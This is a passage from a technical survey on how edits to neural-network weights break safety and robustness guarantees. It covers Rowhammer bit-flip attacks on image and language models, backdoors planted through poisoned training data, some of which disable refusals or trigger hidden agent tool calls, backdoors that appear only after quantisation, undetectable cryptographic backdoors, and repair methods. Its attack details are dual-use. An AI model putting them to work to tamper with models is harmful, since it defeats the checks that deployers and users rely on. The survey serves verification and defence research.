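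Flipping 13 chosen bits of the 93 million in ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A hundred random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point. Rakin and colleagues also found that, in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, 20 chosen flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, again chance, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. An error in the first layer passes through all the later layers and can grow as it does.

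That experiment required gradients and sample images, but Galil and colleagues showed that an attacker who can read and write the weights needs neither. They prioritised flipping the sign bits of large weights in early layers. Two such flips removed 99.8% of the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. In many of the 48 ImageNet models they tested, up to 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy.

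Raghapur and Stamp applied a version of the search by Rakin and colleagues to two small neural networks that detect Android malware. The performance of these networks declined more gradually than that of the image classifiers, although some layers were still highly sensitive.

### Language models

Language models have far more weights than image classifiers, and some researchers expected this redundancy to protect them. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Their attacker knows all the weights, can compute gradients and may flip any bit, but the altered weight must stay within its layer's existing range of values, so a simple check for out-of-range weights would not detect the change.

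With weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping one bit was enough to reduce every model's accuracy to zero on MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The models had scored between 53% and 77% before the attack. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers. Models usually had more than one vulnerable bit. In Qwen3-14B, for example, Guo and colleagues found 40 bits that would each push MMLU accuracy below chance. They report the best of three runs and evaluated each attack on only 100 examples, so these figures show what a determined attacker might achieve, not an average outcome.

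A few flips were also enough in other experiments. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack called GenBFA that took an 8-bit version of LLaMA3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which language models were fairly tolerant when the attacker could flip only the sign bits of floating-point weights. Galil and colleagues later took a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 78% to 0% with two sign flips, so the earlier result may have been due to a weaker search or different models.

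Random flips are usually harmless in language models too, but the exceptions can be severe. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in every 10,000, or well over 100,000 flips per trial. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Most of the 500 trials stayed near the normal level, but 26 exceeded a perplexity of 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

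Liu and Chen then traced some of these failures to single bits that could each reproduce the collapse alone. In those cases, the affected weights all multiplied the same internal signal, which reached a magnitude of about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The error a flip adds to a layer's output equals the change in the weight times the signal it multiplies, so the same flip added about 30 times more error there than it would with a typical signal. Average results, such as those of Rakin and colleagues for 100 random flips, give little information about such rare cases.

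### Whether quantisation protects

The argument for quantisation as a defence is that it limits how much a bit flip can change a weight. An 8-bit weight always stays between −128Δ and 127Δ, whereas one flip can change a floating-point weight from 0.5 to 32,768. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping a leading exponent bit in one randomly chosen floating-point weight could make ResNet-18 malfunction. Zhang and colleagues describe quantised networks as more resistant than floating-point ones, though still vulnerable.

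Limiting how much each flip can change a weight gives little protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, as the 13 flips in ResNet-18 show. Rakin and colleagues also compared 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit versions of four CIFAR-10 networks and found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) raises a more recent objection, that "quantised" networks usually keep a few small groups of parameters at high precision. Image networks with 8-bit weights often store their biases as 32-bit integers, and language models keep the parameters that rescale internal signals at high precision. Flipping a high-order bit of a 32-bit bias can change its stored value by millions, and the network adds that bias on every input.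 In six image networks, a random flip in a typical group of biases produced an expected squared change in the class scores between 65 and 12,000 times larger than a random flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

Their attack, CoarseHammer, can use a flip at any bit in these groups. The attacker must know the network's architecture but not its weights, its gradients or any data. In simulations where every selected bit could flip, the attack reduced each of the ten test models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. For each model, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. When Abumandour and colleagues instead spread up to 64 flips over all the parameters, the median accuracy of five of the six image networks hardly changed, because nearly all the flips landed in 8-bit weights.

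The language-model results of Guo and colleagues fit this explanation. A single flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test when they allowed flips only in 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when they also allowed flips in the parts left in floating point. Quantisation therefore protects against scattered random faults, provided few reach the floating-point parts.

Fine-tuning the network afterwards helps only a little. It changes the weights, which makes an old ranking of bits out of date, but it leaves the number formats unchanged. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six image networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Accuracy fell to chance in every run for four of the networks. The other two recovered some accuracy between flips but ended, on average, at 16.4% and 24.6%, down from about 95%.

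### What the hardware allows

Many published attacks assume that the attacker can flip whichever bit the search selects. In real memory, only some cells can flip, and each flips in only one direction, as *DeepHammer* (2020) explains. Its search therefore considers only bits that the particular memory chip can change. According to *BitFlipScope*, that approach still disabled 11 network architectures with 2 to 24 flips.

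Abumandour and colleagues estimate how restrictive this is. They cite measurements of 40 memory modules in which between 0.11 and 2,065 bits per million could flip, with a median of 33. Suppose the attacker needs r exact bits, has tested m blocks of memory, and finds that any given position in a block is flippable with probability p. If the attacker divides the blocks evenly among the bits, the chance of finding a suitable place for all of them is

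(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

With about a gigabyte of tested memory (m = 262,144) and the median module, a single exact bit is almost certain to be available. For the 13 exact bits in the ResNet-18 attack, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000. The single-flip results for language models are therefore more worrying in practice than the longer sequences, at least if the attacker can move the right part of the model onto the right part of the memory. An attack is easier if it can use any of many different bits. On a very resistant module with 0.01 flippable bits per million, the chance that one exact bit is available is 0.26%, compared with at least 94.8% for some bit in the high-precision parts of an image network.

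Rowhammer can also flip bits the attacker did not target. *ROBBIN* (2026) finds earlier attacks unreliable for this reason. An unintended flip in a floating-point exponent can ruin a network that was supposed to look normal, and an attack that works on one memory chip often fails on another.

Even so, such attacks have worked on real machines. Abumandour and colleagues ran CoarseHammer on a desktop computer with an up-to-date operating system and memory that has a Rowhammer countermeasure. The median attack cut the accuracy of four language models to 25% on MMLU and that of ResNet50 from 96.1% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10. The attacker still had to run a program on the same machine as the victim.

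### Flips that an accuracy test would miss

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that they aim to ruin a network's accuracy in general. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so an attack that reduces a classifier to guessing also removes its robustness. Any routine test of the running network would reveal the damage, but a test of the stored file might not, because Rowhammer changes the copy in memory.

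A targeted attack changes the network's answers on particular inputs and tries to preserve the rest. In a backdoor attack, those inputs contain the attacker's trigger pattern. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) considered earlier software simulations of such attacks often unrealistic. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, they presented the first one carried out from start to finish on actual hardware. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, also carried out a complete backdoor attack, on a computer whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. Across three image networks, each in an 8-bit and a 32-bit version, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 88.9% of the time on average. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger averaged 86.3%. Whether an owner would notice the attack depends on how much it reduced each network's accuracy on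 these inputs. Wang and colleagues also cite OneFlip, an attack that can plant a backdoor in some 32-bit networks by flipping one bit.

Bit flips can also change how a model behaves without reducing its accuracy much. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study language models that send each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. Some experts are especially active when the model ends its answer. Flipping bits in the component that selects experts makes the model use these ones less, so it keeps writing and the customer pays for the extra text. When they switched off such experts by hand, which they treat as an upper limit on what bit flips can achieve, outputs grew by an average of 5,912% across four models. The answers remained largely as good as before, so a benchmark that scores only correctness could miss the fault.

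There is much less evidence on flips that preserve clean accuracy but create adversarial examples, such as the flip from −0.7 to 0.1 in the 4-bit network. Rakin, Galil, Guo, Abumandour and their colleagues measured accuracy, and Liu and Chen measured perplexity and task scores. Wang and colleagues tested clean inputs and inputs with a trigger, but did not search for the worst input in a neighbourhood. Dangarikar and Merkel measured adversarial accuracy after setting weights to zero, which may understate the effect of flips. Setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own size, while flipping the sign bit changes even a tiny 8-bit weight by 128 steps.

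Zhang and colleagues' verifier, BFAVerifier, tries to prove that a quantised network keeps a robustness property under every bit flip that a specified attacker could make. By default, the attacker can alter only one parameter, because Zhang and colleagues consider flipping several bits very slow and unlikely to succeed. In later hardware experiments with 16 prepared blocks of memory, Abumandour and colleagues flipped an average of about 3 to 12 bits in the high-precision parts of each image network and more than 60 in those of each language model. A proof that allows for only one altered parameter would not cover most of those attacks.

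## Backdoors, poisoned training data and changes that appear after compression

Flipping bits in memory requires access to the machine that runs the network. An attacker who controls the training, or just a small part of the training data, can instead shape all the weights before anyone deploys them. The usual aim is a backdoor, which lets the network behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning the fine-tuning data edits an existing network, but if the original training data were poisoned, there is no earlier clean version for comparison.

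### How a backdoor gets into a network

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started this line of research with *BadNets* (2017). They considered users who pay someone else to train a network because training can take weeks on many processors. A dishonest contractor can return a network that is highly accurate on the user's training and validation samples but makes errors on inputs the contractor has chosen. They first demonstrated this on a classifier of handwritten digits.

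*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a simple backdoor attack. The experimenters stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels onto a corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0, to teach the network to associate the square with that class. Measuring the effect required a test set of unaltered images and a second set of images from the other classes with the square added. A developer who does not know about the square would have only the unaltered images, so their tests would not measure its effect.

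An attacker who can write to the weights needs no training data. In the worked example with 101 inputs, the margin before any edit is 0.5x₁, where x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the hundred z inputs are zero in all clean data. Suppose each z is a pixel that can go up to 1, and the attacker adds one neuron:

margin = 0.5x₁ − ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2)

The new neuron outputs zero on clean data, so accuracy stays the same. Setting the three pixels to 1 makes it output 1. The margin is then at most 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the network misclassifies every input that contains the trigger. Further training on clean data does not change the neuron, because a ReLU with a negative input has a gradient of zero.

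Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large language model as for a small one, rather than a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still wrote coherent text.

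Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Phrases that resembled the trigger did not activate it, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would not find the backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened it only slowly.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also matters for backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Without enough clean examples, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

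The attack does not always work, and *ToxScreen* (2026) found no clear pattern in its success across models and goals. A backdoor that causes misclassification succeeded nearly every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that switches off refusals of harmful requests. With most of the successful backdoors, the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. The exception was the refusal backdoor in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models. These models complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test could have revealed the problem.

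### Why a robustness proof can miss the trigger

Suppose a verifier checks the backdoored network with the three-pixel trigger for local robustness, allowing each z to move by up to 0.2. The three pixels then add up to at most 0.6, which is below the added neuron's threshold of 2. The margin is still 0.5x₁ everywhere in the box and never falls below 0.4, so the verifier correctly proves the property. The proof doesn't cover the trigger, because the trigger lies outside X.

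Enlarging the L-infinity ball to include the stamped image does not solve the problem. Stamping a white square on a black background changes nine pixels by the full range of the scale, so the ball has to allow every pixel to change that much. Even a ball with a radius of half the range contains the uniform mid-grey image, whichever image it is centred on. No classifier can therefore be robust at that radius around two images that it assigns to different classes, because it would have to assign the grey image to both.

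A better property changes the shape of X. For example, X could contain every image that differs from a given test image only inside one 3 × 3 patch, at any position and with any pixel values, and P could require the predicted class to stay the same. This covers the white square and every other trigger of that size, so the defender does not have to guess the pattern. A 28 × 28 image has 26 × 26 = 676 possible patch positions. For each position, the verifier checks a box with only nine free coordinates, so checking one image means solving 676 fairly small problems. In the three-pixel example, the check would find the backdoor if z₁, z₂ and z₃ were close enough together to fit in one patch.

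A network without a backdoor may also fail this property, since changing the right nine pixels can make one digit resemble another, so a counterexample is not evidence of tampering. A proof also doesn't cover larger patches, faint patterns spread over the whole image or triggers made of ordinary objects. For a language model, the trigger may be any phrase, and the patch has no obvious equivalent.

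### Poisoning that shrinks the certificate

Poisoned data can also damage robustness without planting a trigger. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked networks certified by randomised smoothing, a method that scales to larger networks than most verifiers can handle. Smoothing turns a network into a vote. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common class. If the winning class has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the result stays the same for any change to the input with a Euclidean length below

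r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At σ = 0.25, vote shares of 90% and 10% give a certified radius of 0.32, while 60% and 40% give only 0.06. The shares are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

The attacker in this study picks one class and alters its training images by an amount too small to notice, leaving the labels correct. Someone who inspects the data sees ships labelled as ships. To choose the alterations, Mehra and colleagues simulated the victim's robust training and adjusted the images so that the trained network would have a smaller average certified radius on the chosen class. They then trained new networks on the poisoned data with three robust training methods. These are the results for the class "ship" in CIFAR-10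 at σ = 0.25, where certified accuracy counts any radius above zero:

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.76% | 26.84% |
| MACER (maximises the certified radius) | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.84% | 72.41% |
| SmoothAdv (adds adversarial training) | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.76% | 55.78% |

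Poisoning aimed at ordinary accuracy had much less effect on robustly trained networks, so an attacker has to target the certificate to damage it. Mehra and colleagues found that such an accuracy attack cut accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% in a normally trained network, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% in one trained on noisy images.

The certificates in this experiment are all correct, because Mehra and colleagues computed them on the poisoned networks. The smaller radii reflect a real loss of robustness, since the average change that PGD needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.754 to 0.132. Owners who certify their final network would therefore get an accurate figure but might not realise how much better it should have been. If the other nine classes held steady, a fall of 59 points in one class would lower the overall certified accuracy by only about 6 points.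 Reporting certified accuracy for each class would make the damage much easier to see.

Other certificates cover the poisoning itself. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that treat training and a single prediction as one function of the training set. Smoothing this function can guarantee that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had altered a limited amount of the training data. In the triple (f, X, P), f is then this function and X is a set of possible training sets. Mehra and colleagues' results do not contradict such guarantees, because the certificates they attacked cover changes to test inputs.

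### What undetectable backdoors imply for a verifier

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable to any inspector with realistic computing power, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to tell any applicant which small change to the application, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount, will guarantee approval.

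Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier. It adds a component that treats part of the input as a digital signature of the rest and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they have the weights. However, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, since the construction does not hide it.

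The second construction also hides the backdoor from an inspector who reads the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network, which have one hidden layer with random weights followed by either cosines or ReLUs. The attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. In the cosine network, adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output and so reverses the classification. Detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems of the kind that underlie modern cryptography. For the ReLU network, the proof relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

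The second result matters most for verification, because a verifier has access to all the weights. The backdoor can turn any input to the network into an adversarial example, so a sound verifier will never prove the network robust at a radius large enough to include the backdoor's changes. If a fast, sound verifier regularly proved robustness at that radius for honestly trained networks of the same kind, its verdicts would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore fail on nearly all the honest networks too, however robust they are. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness.

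The same reasoning also helps defenders. Some training methods, including those behind the certified CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition, produce networks that existing verifiers can certify in reasonable time. If a backdoor in such a network worked near every input, within the certified radius, certified accuracy would fall to zero, so the backdoor would be detectable. The theorem also applies only to efficient algorithms and becomes meaningful only as networks grow. A complete verifier with enough time would find the violation, and might find it quickly on a small network. The second construction does not cover deep networks in which training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive such training.

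A defender's attempt to fine-tune the network may have no effect, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but whose weights do not change under gradient descent. Smoothing is more promising. Averaging the outputs over noisy copies of the input gives robustness to changes much smaller than the noise, regardless of who trained the network. However, adding more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes to the input.

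Both constructions require control of the weights or of the randomness in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot get the same protection. If the rule that defines the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko could install and reconstruct a rule with a simple secret, but could do neither when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding the first of these may be the hardest part in practice.

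### Quantisation and pruning as edits

Developers also change weights for reasons unrelated to attacks. Quantisation rounds the weights, which moves almost all of them by up to half a rounding step. Half a step is about 0.4% of the layer's largest weight at 8 bits and about 7% at 4 bits, and any weight smaller than that becomes zero. Pruning sets selected weights, often the smallest, to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

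Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so the effects often cancel, as in a random edit. They can also add up. In the worked example with 101 inputs, the property fails once g, the weight on each of the hundred z connections, exceeds 0.02. Suppose g is 0.017 and the largest weight in the layer is 1. Rounding the layer's weights then has these effects:

| Precision | g after rounding | Lowest margin in the box | Robust? |
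|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 0.0170 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 8 bits | 0.0157 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 6 bits | 0.0323 | −0.26 | No |
| 4 bits | 0 | 0.34 | Yes |

All four versions classify the clean data correctly, but the 6-bit version is fragile, while those with more or fewer bits are robust. The effect is as strong as it can be because the hundred weights are equal and so all round in the same direction.

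Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that a quantized network's robustness need not consistently rise or fall as the number of bits increases. Rounding causes this. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so the rounded value falls and then rises as precision increases. In a small network they constructed, one input is robust with one or three binary digits after the point but has an adversarial example with two.

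They also trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and analysed it at 6 to 10 bits with a complete verifier that reproduces the integer arithmetic exactly. For comparison, they verified the unrounded network with Reluplex. All the checks finished on 244 test images, with these results:

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust before rounding but not after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% |
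| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% at 6 bits are images that the rounded network misclassifies even without an attack, so an accuracy test would reveal the problem. At 7 bits, clean accuracy is only three points below the unrounded network's, but a proof for the unrounded network would be wrong about the rounded one for 6.6% of the images. Robust accuracy never falls as the number of bits rises, but some individual images are robust at 7 bits and have adversarial examples at 9 and 10.

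Attacks also became a less reliable test at low precision. Giacobbe and colleagues tried a gradient-based attack that found an adversarial example for every vulnerable image in the unrounded network but missed about 10% of them in the 7-bit version.

Rounding can affect fairness as well as robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This gap grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

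### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Rounding doesn't normally push a network toward any particular behavior, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose weights so that it does. This works because many different networks round to the same one. At 6 bits, any g between about 0.016 and 0.048 becomes 0.0323, so a robust network with g = 0.017 and a fragile one with g = 0.04 turn into the same compressed network. A developer who checks the robust network before compression will approve it and then run one that behaves like the fragile network.

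By 2021, researchers had demonstrated hidden behaviour that pruning or quantisation activates. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* adds low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix of weights with a simpler approximation, to these triggers. It also gives levels of compression below which such attacks cannot succeed. For language models, *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists attacks that work across several widely used quantisation methods and others in which the attacker tampers with the quantisation tool. In a related attack, the model seems harmless until its user fine-tunes it.

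In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, neither model swapped the terms for friend and foe in any of the test messages. After compression to 8 bits, the two models swapped 56% and 83% of these terms, and after compression to 4 bits, 82% and 85%. Their scores on a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality fell by 2 to 6 points. A strict acceptance test might detect such a drop, but only if someone ran it on the compressed model.

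Dardini and colleagues generated their messages artificially and warn that the regular wording may have made the false translations easier to learn. They also acknowledge that comparing the two versions' outputs, or testing the translation of critical terms, could expose the attack. Their results show that a check at full precision can miss such a backdoor, but not how often a careful audit of the compressed model would miss one.

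The backdoor depends heavily on the exact number format. When Dardini and colleagues optimised the attack for one 8-bit format, the first model swapped 84% of the terms in that format, but 46%, 5% and 5% in three 4-bit formats. The second model swapped 86% in the 8-bit format and about 5% or 6% in each of the 4-bit formats. Choosing a format the attacker did not expect may therefore disable a backdoor, but a clean result in one 4-bit format does not show that the model is safe in another.

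The check must cover the version that will run, after all pruning and rounding and in its final number format. A publisher who releases a full-precision model for others to compress cannot check the compressed versions in advance, because each user's choice of format and tool may produce a different function f.

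## Repairs made in response to attacks, and what they break

A repair is an edit that a defender makes to remove a known violation of a safety property, usually after an attack or a verifier has found a counterexample. Like any other edit, it can break properties that held before.

### The repair loop

Repair usually runs as a loop. An attack or a verifier finds a counterexample to the robustness property, the defender edits the network to handle that input correctly, and a verifier checks the property again. If the verifier finds another counterexample, the defender edits the network to handle all the counterexamples found so far. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property. If the defender has only an attack to check with, the loop ends when the attack finds no more counterexamples, which doesn't prove that none exist.

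The two-input network with output y = 0.4·ReLU(x₃) + 0.6·ReLU(x₄) needs two rounds of repair to satisfy y < 0.3. The verifier's counterexample was (0.675, 0.05), where y is exactly 0.3. Suppose the defender edits only the two output weights. Lowering 0.6 to 0.59 brings y down to 0.295 at that input, but the next check finds another counterexample at the corner (1, −1), where y is 1.264. The smallest total change that brings y below 0.3 at both inputs lowers the same weight to just below −0.0125. If the defender sets it to −0.02, y is 0.288 at the corner. This is now the maximum over the input box, so the property holds and no further repair is needed.

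The repair also broke the guarantee that y is never negative, which had held because both output weights were positive. At (1, 0.2), y is now −0.0128. A defender who checked only that y < 0.3 would not notice.

### Provably minimal modifications

One way to limit such damage is to change the weights as little as possible. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) define a minimal modification as the network closest to the original that gives acceptable answers on a finite list of inputs. They measure distance by either the largest change to any weight (the L-infinity norm) or the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the L1 norm).

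Their method holds the inputs fixed and uses a verifier to search for a change of weights that corrects the network's outputs on them, whereas a verifier normally holds the weights fixed and searches for a bad input. If only one layer changes, the values entering that layer are constants, and the unknown changes pass through the rest of the network as ordinary inputs would. An existing verifier can therefore do the search, and repeating it with different limits on the size of the change finds the smallest change that works. Changing several layers at once would multiply the unknowns together, which makes the problem much harder.

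Goldberger and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
y₁ = h₁ − h₂
y₂ = h₂ − h₁

For the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the scores are (−2, 2) and the network predicts the second class. Suppose the correct class is the first, and the defender may edit only the output layer. The smallest edit in the L-infinity norm that ties the scores for this input changes both weights on h₂ by 1, to zero. Changing both weights slightly more makes the network predict the first class.

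This minimal change to the weights drastically changes the network's outputs. With both weights on h₂ at zero, y₁ is h₁ and y₂ is −h₁, so the second class can never win. At (1, 0), for example, the scores change from (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

Goldberger and colleagues repeatedly repaired and rechecked the ACAS Xu network in which Katz and colleagues had found a violation of Property 8. They edited only the last layer and minimised the L1 norm of the change. The first two repairs each changed a single weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. After the third repair, the check ran for several days without finishing, and they stopped it. They had removed some violations but could not tell whether others remained. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, so correcting one did little to correct the next.

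They also measured how much minimal edits reduce accuracy, using an MNIST digit network with 150 hidden neurons. Its developers had trained it to give deliberately odd answers on 100 secret images, called watermarks, so they could later prove ownership. Removing a watermark means changing the network's answer on one chosen input, which is the same calculation as correcting one error. The smallest L-infinity edit to the output layer changed nearly all 1,500 weights by about 0.34 and lowered accuracy from 97% to an average of 87%. The smallest L1 edit made large changes to very few weights. Accuracy then averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. Removing five watermarks at once lowered average accuracy to 59% with L-infinity edits and 86% with L1 edits.

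### What different repairs guarantee

Adversarial training is the most common response to attacks. It changes weights throughout the network. It doesn't prove the network robust, because it corrects only the bad inputs found by the attack used in training.

Fine-tuning on counterexamples takes less computation, because the defender trains only on a small set of known errors, but it can damage behaviour elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned the ACAS Xu network that violates Property 8, using points sampled from ten two-dimensional slices of the property's input region. The original network got three of these points wrong, and the fine-tuned one got 181 wrong. The fine-tuned network also made errors on 650 of 5,466 other points that the original had classified correctly.

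Some repairs edit selected neurons instead. *DeepProv* (2025) reports a repair that raised an MNIST network's adversarial accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 73.8% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The choice of layer mattered, since repairing only the middle of the three layers raised adversarial accuracy to just 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy by more than three points. Repairs made for one attack often gave partial protection against others, but all of this evidence comes from running attacks, so a better attack could still succeed.

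Sotoudeh and Thakur's own method keeps two copies of the weights. The first copy determines which ReLUs are active for a given input, and the defender leaves it unchanged. The second calculates the output, and the defender edits one of its layers. Because the edit cannot switch any ReLU on or off, the output changes in proportion to the edit. A linear program can therefore find the smallest edit to that layer that provably works, or prove that none exists.

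The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. In one example, a network with a single input x outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5, −1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 1.5, with straight lines in between. The repaired output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. A straight line stays in that range if its ends do, so the linear program only needs to constrain the output at these three points. Changing one weight by −0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, all within the range.

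A drawback of keeping the old on/off pattern is that the output can jump where the pattern changes. Another of their repairs to the same network requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest edit that meets both requirements makes the output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump.

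In larger tests, provable repair had smaller side effects than fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 difficult photographs, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. After the repair, it classified all of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning lowered that accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The advantage was smaller on foggy MNIST digits. Provable repair, applied to the layer where it did least harm, lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 points and raised it on new foggy ones by 42.9. Well-tuned fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points and raised it on foggy ones by 60, but with other settings accuracy on clear digits fell by 31.4 points.

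*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains the network against a verifier's bounds. At each stage it computes bounds on the outputs over the whole input set X and measures how far they extend beyond the permitted set P. Training then reduces this excess while trying to preserve accuracy. In the two-input example, the bound on y is 1.28, which exceeds the limit of 0.3 by 0.98. If training cut the output weights to 0.05 and 0.15, the bound would be 0.28, which is within the limit. Once the excess is zero, the bounds prove the property for all of X. This guarantee is much broader than one for a list of inputs, but it is available only where the bounds are tight enough to train against.

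More recent work has extended provable repair to larger networks. *WARP* (2026), one of the stronger of these methods, repairs transformers that classify text. Earlier provable methods for such models edited only the final layer, which has few weights because there are usually two to five classes. *WARP* edits inner layers by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem in which every input on a repair list must end with a positive margin and every input on a second list, the remain-set, must keep its required margin. The procedure stops only when all the margins are large enough.

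It also certifies a small radius around each repaired input. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, every point within m/L of an input with margin m gets the same class as that input. For example, with a margin of 2 and an L of 100, the radius is 0.02. Calculated values of L tend to be large for deep networks, so these radii may be very small.

The repairs differ most in which inputs their guarantees cover:

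| Repair | Inputs it responds to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Bad inputs found near the training data | None |
| Fine-tuning | Known counterexamples | None |
| Minimal modification | A finite list | Acceptable answers on the list, with the smallest edit to one layer |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair | A finite list or low-dimensional regions | Acceptable answers on all of them, with the smallest edit to one layer |
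| ART | A whole input set X | The property holds on all of X |
| WARP | A repair list and a remain-set | Margins on both lists, and a radius around each repaired input |

### Protection against one kind of attack
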